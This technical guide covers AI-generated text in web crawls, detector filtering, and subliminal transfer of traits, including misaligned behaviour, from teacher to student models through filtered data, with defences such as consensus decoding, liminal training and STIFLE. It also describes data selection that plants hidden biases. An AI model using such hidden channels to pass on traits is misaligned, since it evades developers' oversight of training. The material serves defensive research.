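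A study for the Pew Research Center, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used the same archive and the same open Pangram model but found a much lower share, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text, which make up about 42% of captures, while Pew describes no such cut. Pew also reports the raw share of flagged pages, without correcting for those the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag 13–19% of pages if they counted all English captures. They present this as consistent with Pew's 10%, but 10% is outside that range. The remaining gap may come from Pew using a stricter detector setting, since the model flagged only about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT.

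Other counts cover only new pages. In Pew's sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship, though only 10–15% of all pages carry a date. According to Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal and colleagues also found about 35% among English pages newly saved by the Internet Archive in mid-2025, and the search-marketing firm Graphite classified nearly half of new English articles as mainly AI-generated. The share Graphite measured had barely changed for over a year. The AI-generated share of all pages could still be rising, because new pages are being added to a web full of older, human-written ones.

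He and Govindan estimate that models wrote most of the prose on 20.9% of the websites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound because open detectors miss text from the newest models.

A developer can reasonably start by assuming that about a quarter of a complete new crawl in all languages is AI-generated. If the developer adds only recent English pages to an older corpus, a third to a half is more realistic.

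### What a page filter achieves

If a crawl of a million pages contains 240,000 generated pages and 760,000 human-written ones, a filter with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate removes 216,000 generated pages and 7,600 human-written ones. The remaining 776,400 pages include 24,000 generated ones, or about 3%. With 50% sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, 120,000 generated pages remain, about 14% of what is left.

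The next table repeats the calculation with error rates closer to those that Visokay and colleagues measured. The combined rates are based on how often both detectors flagged the same text. The last row assumes that Binoculars has its intended false positive rate of 1% outside English.

| Filter | Sensitivity | False positives | Human pages lost | Generated share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, strong | 90% | 1% | 7,600 | 3.1% |
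| Assumed, weak | 50% | 1% | 7,600 | 13.8% |
| Open Pangram, English | 72% | 4.5% | 34,200 | 8.5% |
| Either detector flags, English | 87% | 7.4% | 56,200 | 4.2% |
| Both detectors flag, English | 58% | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 11.7% |
| Binoculars, other languages | 15% | 1% | 7,600 | 21.3% |

The share of generated text that remains after filtering depends almost entirely on sensitivity, and the false-positive rate determines how much human text the developer loses. Requiring both detectors to agree protects human pages very well, but the 58% figure is probably optimistic because they rarely agree on recent crawls.

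A single threshold for the whole crawl is a bad idea because error rates and the share of generated pages both vary so much. With open Pangram at 72% sensitivity, about 15% of the pages removed from .com would be human, compared with about 43% on .gov, which has so little generated text. The filter does even worse on bilingual pages. In a million of them, about 202,000 are generated, and the filter would remove about 227,000 human ones.

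Checking a page's date is an easy way to avoid some of these losses. If an archive captured the same text before 2022, the page doesn't need to be run through a detector. Only newer pages need testing, and a flag is more likely to be correct on these because more of them are generated.

### Sampling suspect pages less often

A developer can reduce a page's influence without deleting it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used detector scores to decide how often each text should appear in training. They tested this in a self-consuming loop with two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million).

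The researchers split the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2 into blocks of 512 tokens. In each round, the latest model generated the second half of every block from the first half. To make the next model, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on an unlabeled mix of human and generated blocks. They varied the proportions and in some runs included output from earlier rounds.

Their detector, a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier, estimated the probability q that each block was generated. The researchers sampled blocks for training with probability proportional to (1 − q)^b, where b is at least 1. A block with q = 0.5 is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.95 when b = 1, and a hundred times as likely when b = 2. They drew 1.5 times as many blocks as the pool contained and used no block more than ten times.

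After nine rounds, perplexity was lower than with ordinary training on the whole pool in all twelve comparisons, by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven and by 26% in the other. The generated text usually also became more varied or easier to read, but in three of the six SmolLM2 comparisons it resembled human text less closely.

When half of the pool was human, the method even beat training on the human half alone, which is what a perfect filter would leave. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text has value. They may be right, but some of the benefit could come from longer training, because their method drew three times as many blocks as the human half contains. The detector's task was also fairly easy, because GPT-2's output becomes less like human writing as the loop goes on, whereas much of the generated text on today's web comes from far better models. The experiment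 only fine-tuned small models, so it is weak evidence about pretraining.

Down-weighting is still attractive for a developer with an unreliable detector. Suppose the developer runs open Pangram on the million pages above but samples flagged pages a tenth as often instead of removing them. The generated share of the training sample is then 10.4%, compared with 8.5% after removal, but the 34,200 wrongly flagged human pages stay in the pool, and a rare fact on one of them can still appear in a later round. Removal makes more sense for pages with very high scores, or when the developer has more text than it can use.

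### Filtering whole websites

Judging a site by several of its pages is more accurate than judging each page alone. He and Govindan ran Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. To test it, they used sites from 2014 as human examples and created generated examples by having eight language models replace the main text on copies of others. In at least nine of ten trials, the method misclassified no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the generated ones. With one page per site, the figures were 0.70% and 15.2%.

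Averaging across pages works only to the extent that mistakes on different pages are independent. Binoculars alone flagged 87% of the pages on generated sites. If its misses were independent, a majority vote over 15 pages would miss about 0.02% of these sites. The actual figure was 1.5%, which suggests that misses tend to cluster on the same sites. Repeated text is one likely reason. Before removing short pages, lists and text that recurs across a site, He and Govindan had a false-positive rate of 1.7% and missed 13.7% of the generated sites.

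The method also leaves most of the web unclassified. Of about 1.3 million sites selected from Common Crawl, only 117,069 had 15 suitable pages. It suits sites where one source wrote nearly everything. If a newspaper publishes some generated articles, or some users of a forum paste in chatbot answers, the method would keep or remove the entire site.

So the two approaches work best together. A developer can remove sites that are almost certainly AI-generated, then sample suspicious pages on the remaining sites less often. A borderline page score is also more suspicious when most other pages on the site look generated.

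### What ordinary cleaning does

Before running any detector, developers typically clean a crawl by extracting the main text, identifying the language, applying simple rules about length, punctuation and repetition, and removing near-duplicates. These steps remove spam and broken pages, but fluent chatbot prose easily satisfies the rules.

Some filtering rules could raise the share of AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that keeping only pages of 300 words or more would raise it from about 24% to 30%, and that keeping only English pages would raise it to 33%. Favouring well-connected sites lowers the share.

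Some pipelines add a classifier that scores text quality. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, an open pretraining dataset, was trained on examples of good text that came partly from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The one for FineWeb-Edu, another open dataset, was trained on a Llama model's ratings of how educational web pages are. Classifiers trained this way could plausibly give higher scores to the tidy explanations that chatbots write. A developer can check by comparing their scores for human and model-written pages on the same subjects.

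Ordinary cleaning doesn't reliably catch errors either. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a public code-cleaning pipeline kept 95.0% of real code and 93.6% of a set of generated samples, two thirds of them defective. The pipeline checks the code's format but not its correctness. The generated samples came from a service that deliberately produces bad training data, so their defect rate isn't typical of generated code.

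### Which text deserves removal

Detectors wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. Open Pangram wrongly flags 7.9% of English pages on the most central sites and 2.7% on the least central, so it wrongly removes a larger share of pages from the platforms and institutions where generated text is rarest. It also wrongly flags bilingual pages, which could remove much of the text by people who write in two languages from a multilingual corpus. Binoculars more often wrongly flags short pages and pages on government and university sites, and it puts scripture and other widely quoted texts at risk of removal.

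A flagged page, like a watermarked one, may also be one that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. Pangram and Binoculars give very different results on such co-written text, so choosing a detector partly means deciding whether to keep edited human writing in the corpus. He and Govindan deliberately count polished sites as human, and their method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them.

Text that a model wrote from a short prompt is less useful for training. It mostly repeats what models already produce, and a developer who wants such text can generate it with a known teacher and a provenance record. The case for removal is strongest when the text may come from an earlier model in the developer's own family, because traits pass most reliably between models with the same base. Ordinary detectors don't identify which model wrote a text, so finding text from that family would require the developer's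 own watermark or a classifier trained to recognize it.

Before using any filter, a developer should measure its errors on the crawl itself. The developer can measure the false-positive rate for each language and type of site using pages captured before 2022. To measure sensitivity, the developer can have several current models write pages on the same subjects, and repeat the test whenever a widely used new model comes out. The developer can then train small models on unfiltered, filtered and down-weighted versions of the crawl to test whether the filter improves predictions of held-out human text, including text from the groups it flags most often.

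## Choosing teacher models to limit inherited traits

A developer who replaces model-generated web text with the output of a chosen teacher model knows where the text came from. The student may still pick up the teacher's dispositions, and searching the text for suspicious words won't prevent this. But the developer controls which model is the teacher, and that matters a lot.

### Owls in the numbers

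In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

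Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with cats. Teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and the training set contained 10,000 lists. Before training, the model named cats in 2.0% of its answers to 50 questions about favourite animals. After training, the rate averaged 67.7% over six runs (95% interval: 49% to 86%).

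Cloud and colleagues found that transfer depends on teacher and student having the same base model or closely matched ones. A shared base doesn't guarantee transfer. When Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals, their Qwen students didn't acquire a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. The proof doesn't cover students with different starting weights.

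Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of why the base model matters. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift makes the model write about cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely in its output. Filtering removes the references to cats but leaves these side effects. A student with the same weights can reproduce them by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a model with different weights, the same side effects don't correspond to that vector.

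Two of their experiments support this account. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. They also extracted vectors for ten traits from Qwen and from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding a model's own vector generally helped it predict its own trait-influenced text. But adding OLMo's vector for the same trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written.

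### Tests across model families

Blank and colleagues then trained students on the other model's numbers. The table shows how often each student named the target animal, with the untrained student's rate in brackets.

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
| Qwen to OLMo | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

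All three Qwen students ended up below their starting rates. The largest increase in the other direction was 1.3 percentage points, for dogs. This increase is probably noise from fine-tuning, since the rate for tigers fell by more than five points in both directions.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, set up a harder test. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each wrote 40,000 number lists under a biased prompt. For every pairing, the researchers had the student score the teacher's lists by how much more probable the biased prompt made them, and they trained it on the top 10,000. This should favour transfer, since the student sees the examples in which it can best recognise the trait. The rates of owl preference were:

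| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Liu and colleagues also used teachers with a prompt that made them misaligned. The Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time with a Qwen teacher, but at most 0.4% of the time with a Llama or Gemma teacher. The Gemma student showed the same pattern at lower rates. The Llama student stayed below 1% even with a Llama teacher, so its results can't show whether using a teacher with a different base protects the student. A very small leak between model families remains possible, because the Qwen student taught by Gemma preferred owls about twice as often as untrained Qwen, which had a rate of 1.1% elsewhere in the paper.

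A teacher with a different base can still come from the same company as the student. Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the 7-billion model's cat-influenced numbers. These models' preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. So inheritance depends on the pretraining run, and a developer who wants Qwen's style could use a larger Qwen to teach a smaller one if the two were pretrained separately.

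OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think are fine-tuned from the same base, and the steering vectors from each helped predict the other's output, even on number lists. Blank and colleagues didn't train a student in this case, but the result suggests that choosing a teacher with a different name and different fine-tuning gives little protection if it shares the student's base.

The training method may matter too. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. When Blank and colleagues updated all the weights instead, none of the three models they tried acquired the animal preference. But they found a weaker form of transfer with traits such as writing like a pirate, so full fine-tuning isn't a reliable safeguard. The rates above may still overstate the danger for developers who use full fine-tuning.

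### Where a different base doesn't help

A student from any family can learn a trait that is visible in the text. If a teacher gives reckless medical advice or flatters its readers, the student learns from the meaning of the words, without any hidden signal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) includes a harmless example. In the one main experiment that didn't require the teacher and student to share a base model, students trained on maths solutions written in French, and ordinary fine-tuning taught them the language along with the maths.

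Filtering should catch visible traits, but some traits are hard to recognise in any single example. Liu and colleagues cite work by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents at work. This may be because a long series of actions can show a disposition, such as carelessness with other people's files, even when no sentence mentions it.

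A model can also influence a student by selecting its training data. Blank and colleagues describe a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that picks a subset of existing training data so that a student trained on it acquires a bias absent from the full set. Yanagisawa and colleagues note that the method works on preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Liu and colleagues list this work among studies that found that transfer between different models is weaker but still occurs. A developer who chooses an unrelated teacher may therefore reintroduce the problem by letting a model closely related to the student select the best answers.

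A model's name doesn't always show which model it was built from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has DeepSeek's name, but its weights started out as a Qwen model's. Meta made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, so these sizes of Llama are more closely related than the sizes of Qwen2.5 that Blank and colleagues tested. It is an open question whether traits pass between models related by this kind of pruning.

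It is also unclear how much it matters if two model families were trained on each other's output. Such training makes their visible behavior more alike, so two unrelated teachers may share a fault. But it probably doesn't recreate the hidden channel, which depends on the weights. Qwen, Llama and Gemma were presumably all trained on plenty of generated web text, yet transfer between them was close to zero.

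The teacher may itself have inherited a trait from an earlier teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and finds that a trait can survive ten rounds, although it died out in one chain. In three other chains, the models at that point still expressed the trait in 11 to 15 of 60 tests when the system prompt matched. They never expressed it with an empty prompt, but a measurement of their internal activations detected it on every prompt tested. An ancestry check should therefore cover the models that taught the teacher as well as its base model.

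### Using several teachers

A developer who can't find one trustworthy teacher might split the data generation equally among four. If only one of them shares the student's base model, it generates a quarter of the data, which weakens any hidden signal but doesn't remove it.

Using several teachers also seems to reduce narrowing. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to questions from Dolly, a human-written dataset. The answers came from a Llama model alone, from four models of different families, or from the original human writers. They then measured the perplexity of each tuned model's answers under the untuned 8-billion-parameter model, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. It averaged 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after four sources and 2.68 after human answers, compared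 with 1.30 for the untuned model's own output. Training on four sources also left both models better at predicting human text than training on one.

But the single source and the student were always Llama models, so the improvement might come from having four teachers or from having some that weren't Llama. A single non-Llama teacher would have been a useful comparison. The experiment also covers only one round of fine-tuning and doesn't test whether hidden traits transfer.

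### Keeping only what the sources agree on

Averaging several sources dilutes each one's faults. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, try to remove them instead. Their method assumes that a developer has bought datasets for the same task from several suppliers and knows which example came from whom. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each supplier's dataset. These copies are the teachers.
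2. Have the teachers jointly write new answers to all the original prompts, choosing each token by a rule that requires agreement.
3. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 2%, one teacher gives it 40% and the other leaves it at 2%. Averaging the two teachers would give 21%, which keeps half of the first teacher's increase. The minimum rule takes the lowest value, 2%, then rescales all the tokens' values to add up to one. A second rule uses changes from the base model. If the teachers all raise a token's probability, or all lower it, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's value.

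Narang and colleagues tested this on hidden preferences. Both datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also contained number lists from a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. With the second rule, the final student produced the joke marker in 86.17% of its answers, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 points higher in total than the base model's. Simply pooling the datasets left more of the unwanted preference in the student.

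In a more practical test, four teachers learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model. Between 2.5% and 5.0% of their medical answers were bad. Even three bad teachers couldn't pass on the fault, because the rule required all four to agree.

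Requiring unanimity also removes useful skills. When Narang and colleagues took the jokes out of one of four datasets, joint writing under the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Requiring only three of the four teachers to agree raised that to 104. But in the medical test, the same three-of-four rule produced 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 with one, two and three bad teachers. To choose how many teachers must agree, the developer therefore has to guess how many suppliers might share a fault.

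This guess is hardest when the suppliers aren't really independent. If all four generated their datasets with the same commercial model, its trait is present in each and passes the vote. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that a single supplier posing as several could defeat the method in the same way. Provenance records from the suppliers would help. The method also uses a lot of computing power, because every teacher has to evaluate every token of the new answers, but the developer only has to do this once, since the finished student runs as a single model.

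### Models that learn from one another

Different teachers can still degrade together if they learn from each other. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. In every round, each learning model trains only on new data from its sources. A source that never changes, such as a supply of human data or a frozen model, counts as stable.

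Wu and colleagues define collapse as an error much larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. They show that a model collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a model that gets no data, even indirectly, from a stable source. Three models that train only on one another therefore collapse, however different they are. If one of them also receives fresh human data each round, the other two learn from that data indirectly, and the errors of all three stay under control.

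A model whose developer keeps good human data can still drift if it also learns from a teacher whose owner doesn't keep such data. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output. The second model drifts without limit and causes the first to do the same.

The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators, all in the replace regime. Vu and colleagues found broadly similar behavior in small language models trained on their own pooled output. By this standard, the safest teacher is a frozen checkpoint or a model whose owner keeps adding human text. A frozen teacher's errors still limit the student, as Dohmatob and colleagues describe, but they don't grow.

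### When the teacher must share the student's base

A developer often has no suitable outside model to use as a teacher. Its own strongest model may be the only one that can do the task, or a competitor's terms of use may forbid training on the output of the competitor's models. Several methods are meant to limit the transfer of traits in this situation.

**Liminal training**, which Yanagisawa and colleagues propose, holds the student close to its base model early on. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty:

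loss = prediction error + λ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and the student's. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to zero. The formula isn't specific to any trait, so the developer doesn't need to know what the teacher might pass on.

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and measured the probability that each would answer with the target animal, averaged over the course of training. On number lists, ordinary fine-tuning raised that probability by 3.0 percentage points on average and liminal training by 0.2. Results varied widely between models. Liminal training cut the gain from 9.1 points to 0.1 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the 1.5-billion version hadn't acquired the preferences even with ordinary fine-tuning.

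Liminal training was less effective when the teacher wrote maths solutions. The average trait gain fell from 3.3 points to 0.85, but Gemma still gained 4.1 points, down from 13.3. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose by 22.2 points with liminal training and 23.0 without it. The largest shortfall was in Llama, which gained 27.5 points instead of 34.8. Applying the penalty only in the last epoch worked worse, possibly because the student had already acquired the trait by then.

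**Trait-direction control**, from Liu and colleagues, targets one trait at a time. Before training, the developer defines a score using the probabilities that the base model gives to a fixed set of answers. These answers are chosen so that the score separates a biased prompt from neutral ones. During training, a penalty applies only when the score leaves a narrow range. In Qwen, this cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% without lowering accuracy on the number task. A general KL penalty strong enough to match that reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Results varied by trait and model. Owl preference in Qwen fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, but dog preference fell only from 28.9% to 13.6%, and Llama's accuracy dropped by around four points in the animal tests.

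Liminal training also uses a KL penalty, but the 12-point figure may not apply to it. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that relaxing the penalty over time preserves more of the task than keeping it constant, and the two papers use different tasks. A direct comparison would be more informative than the 12-point figure. Trait-direction control can only guard against traits that the developer has thought of, and a real teacher's worst trait may not be among them.

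*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes **STIFLE**, a method for finding an unknown trait in a teacher model. It assumes that the trait affects everything the teacher writes to about the same degree, whereas different tasks use different skills. The developer has the teacher write several datasets for unrelated tasks, fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each, and compares the changes in the weights. The method looks for a direction in which the average change is large compared with how much the change varies between datasets.

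A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose training on three datasets moves the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The average change is five times as large for the skill. But the average divided by the variance is 150 for the trait and only 0.83 for the skill, so the trait ranks higher by this measure.

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on ten tasks, including code, summaries and lists of names, using a Qwen teacher with a preference for one animal. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In the cases they report, removing the right amount eliminated the preference and preserved the student's performance on the task. When they instead moved the weights far along the same line, the student mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer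 could use this method to identify the trait.

STIFLE examines changes in a student's weights, so it can't identify which documents to delete. It always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait, and someone has to interpret the result. It may miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, since the method relies on consistency. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA training and animal preferences.

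**Paraphrasing** is the least reliable of these methods. Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the prompts in the biased datasets, but students still acquired the traits in many cases, not very surprisingly, since the teacher's answers stayed in the data. Paraphrasing can also add a trait. Blank and colleagues had a tiger-loving Llama model rephrase an ordinary instruction dataset while preserving its meaning, then removed references to tigers. A student with the same base model still came to prefer tigers. A developer that has its own model rephrase web pages should therefore treat that model as a teacher, even if people wrote every source page.

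Egan and colleagues claim that all earlier defences require knowledge of the trait. This is true of some, such as inoculation prompting, which adds the instruction that brings out the trait to the training examples so that the student doesn't absorb it as a general habit. It isn't true of all:

| Method | Must the developer know the trait? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a different base | No | A trait that isn't visible in the text |
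| Consensus of several sources | No | Independent datasets for the same task |
| Liminal training | No | The base model's probabilities during training |
| STIFLE | No | Several varied datasets from one teacher |
| Trait-direction control | Yes | A score for each trait |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | An instruction that brings out the trait |

### Picking a teacher

Most developers should first look for a capable teacher with a different base model from the student, and still run ordinary checks for visible faults. This takes little extra effort if a good one is available. If the only unrelated teachers are much weaker, their mistakes may do more harm than a hidden preference would, particularly in answers that nobody can check. A developer can estimate the harm from a weaker teacher by having each candidate answer the same few thousand prompts, training a small student on each set of answers,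 and comparing the students on the task and on held-out human text.

Text from an unfamiliar teacher is also less predictable to the student. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other models of similar size and 7.04 on human answers. Training on less predictable text will probably change the student more, which could increase variety but might disturb existing skills.

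Checking ancestry is easy if both models' weights are public. The documentation usually names the base model, and the developer can confirm it by comparing the weights. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's weights very close to those of its base, while separate pretraining runs produce weights that don't match in this way. A shared tokenizer or architecture is much weaker evidence, because unrelated developers often reuse these. If either model is closed, the developer has to rely on what its owner says.

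The transfer effect might serve as a rough test of whether a closed teacher model shares a base with the student. The developer could tell the teacher to love an uncommon animal, collect 10,000 number lists from it, train the student on them and see whether the student acquires the preference. A clear increase over a student trained on ordinary lists would strongly suggest a shared base. No increase would mean little, because related models sometimes fail to pass on a trait, as Liu and colleagues' Llama results show. This test is only a suggestion, and developers would first need to try it on pairs of models with known ancestry.

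Before using a large dataset, the developer should also train a control student. The control starts from the same weights as the real student and learns from answers to the same prompts, but the answers come from a neutral teacher, such as the suspect teacher's checkpoint from before its last fine-tuning. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell inherited traits from the changes that any fine-tuning causes, like the drop in tiger preference in Blank and colleagues' tests. The developer also needs to train each student several times, because results can vary widely between runs. Liu and colleagues' owl rate of 30.7%, for example, had a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

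The comparison should cover more than the trait the developer suspects. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher preferring emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of their 900 cases, at least one of the 29 other traits in the category gained more than the teacher's own. Chance alone would give about 97%, so the teacher's own trait did have an advantage. A developer worried about political bias should therefore test for related attitudes as well.

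The wording of the test can also affect whether a trait appears. Egan and colleagues' student models, trained on step-by-step reasoning, showed little of the trait until the researchers asked for such reasoning in the test questions. The developer should test with an empty system prompt, the one used in training and those that real users will encounter. If the weights are available, examining the model's internals is also worthwhile, because the tenth-round models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* seemed free of the trait when their prompt was empty. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method for identifying acquired traits from a student's LoRA weights without the training data.

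How much of this effort is worthwhile depends partly on evidence that doesn't exist yet. Most of the students in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the traits were preferences for an animal that researchers had deliberately given the teacher. The misaligned teachers are more worrying, but researchers also created them with a simple prompt or fine-tuning set. A trait that arises by accident in a much larger model could be weaker and harder to describe.

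If the real student and the control differ, the developer can help explain the difference by training a third student, with an unrelated base, on the suspect teacher's data. If the third student also acquires the trait, the cause is probably visible in the text, and better filtering may remove it. If only the student that shares the teacher's base acquires it, the developer should change the teacher.

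## Generating varied synthetic data

Even a well-chosen teacher produces a poor dataset if it keeps writing the same few examples. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model 20 separate times, at a temperature of 1.0, to fill in the currency for a function call (a structured request to a piece of software). The model chose US dollars 16 times, and when asked for TikTok usernames, it chose "john_doe" 16 times.

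A model given the same prompt again can't see its earlier answers, so it draws from the same probabilities each time. If one answer has a probability of 80%, two separate draws will both return it 64% of the time. An answer with a probability of 0.1% turns up about once in 1,000 draws, and those draws also produce about 800 copies of the most likely answer. Longer texts rarely repeat exactly, but the same openings, examples and arguments recur in slightly different words.

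Training after the base-model stage makes this worse. *PRISM* (2026) describes how the output of models trained this way concentrates on a small set of familiar answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this partly to "typicality bias", which means that people who rate answers tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. Training on their ratings then makes such text more likely.

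### Measuring variety

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Divide the number of different n-word sequences by the number of all such sequences | Meaning: ten paraphrases of one fact score well, and so does gibberish |
| Embedding distance | Turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning, then average the distances between pairs | Truth and shared structure; a few off-topic texts can also raise the average |
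| Duplicate rate | Count the texts that match another one exactly or closely | An old idea in new words |
| Topic coverage | Count the topics on a prepared list that have at least one text | Topics missing from the list, and how well the texts treat the others |

A single diversity score can be badly wrong. Greenstein and colleagues' method (described below) produced 20 different currencies. A measure based on file compression, where repetitive text is expected to compress better, gave this set 0.292, lower than the 0.305 it gave the set with 16 dollars. Cluster entropy is calculated by grouping similar values, and it rises with the number and evenness of the groups. It ranked the two sets correctly, giving the varied one 4.32, the highest possible score for 20 values, and the repetitive one 1.02. But it also gave 4.32 to a set of Instagram usernames in which 19 of the 20 were an interest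 or role followed by a number, such as "NatureNerd_44".

Variety scores also depend on how much text the developer measures. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated comments with human ones on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019. As the sets of comments grew, variety scores fell for both, but faster for the generated comments. A developer should therefore compare sets of equal size that are large enough to show the repetition.

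Varied synthetic data can still be unrealistic. Real users ask about dollars more often than about Bulgarian leva, so a dataset that mentions every currency equally often doesn't reflect real use. It helps to compare the frequencies in the synthetic data with those in a human sample.

### Starting from human documents

The most direct way to vary what a model writes is to put a different human document in each prompt and ask for a new version of it. Maini and colleagues introduced this method for pretraining in 2024 as WRAP, and question-and-answer pairs were its most successful format. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC added other formats, such as multiple-choice questions and logic problems. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a study by the data firm DatologyAI, varies format, style and structure further. It lists the Chinese model Kimi K2 among those that rely substantially on rephrasing.

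For its main comparison, DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. In most runs, half of the tokens came from the same good web pages, and only the other half changed. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Other half of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The same pages again | 45.5% |
| Summaries of the same pages | 46.7% |
| Text that a larger model wrote from a list of topics (Cosmopedia) | 47.1% |
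| Rephrased versions of other, lower-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rephrased versions of the same pages | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full recipe | 50.4% |

Training on rephrased versions of the same pages scored 3.7 points higher than repeating the pages, although rephrasing added no new source documents. Rephrased pages from elsewhere added new content but helped slightly less, probably because the sources were worse. The rephrasing model may have added some of its own knowledge, so the changes in wording and format may not explain the whole gain.

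Longer runs suggest that using many styles helps. DatologyAI trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. The models scored 56.6% with ordinary web text only, 58.4% with question-and-answer rephrasing, 61.1% with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic data and 63.7% with DatologyAI's own. The single-style datasets' advantage levelled off during training, while the advantage of DatologyAI's data kept growing. But the datasets also started from different pages, so style can't explain the whole difference. Cosmopedia, another dataset that levelled off, had only 27 billion tokens, and the model must have seen it about 15 times in the study's longest run. DatologyAI also sells data curation, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison.

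Rephrasing doesn't need a large model. Students trained on the output of Llama rephrasers with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Four rephrasers from different families gave results within one point of each other, and the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the best data. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. Rewriting a page with a 3-billion-parameter model therefore takes about a quarter of the computation needed to train an 8-billion-parameter student on the result once.

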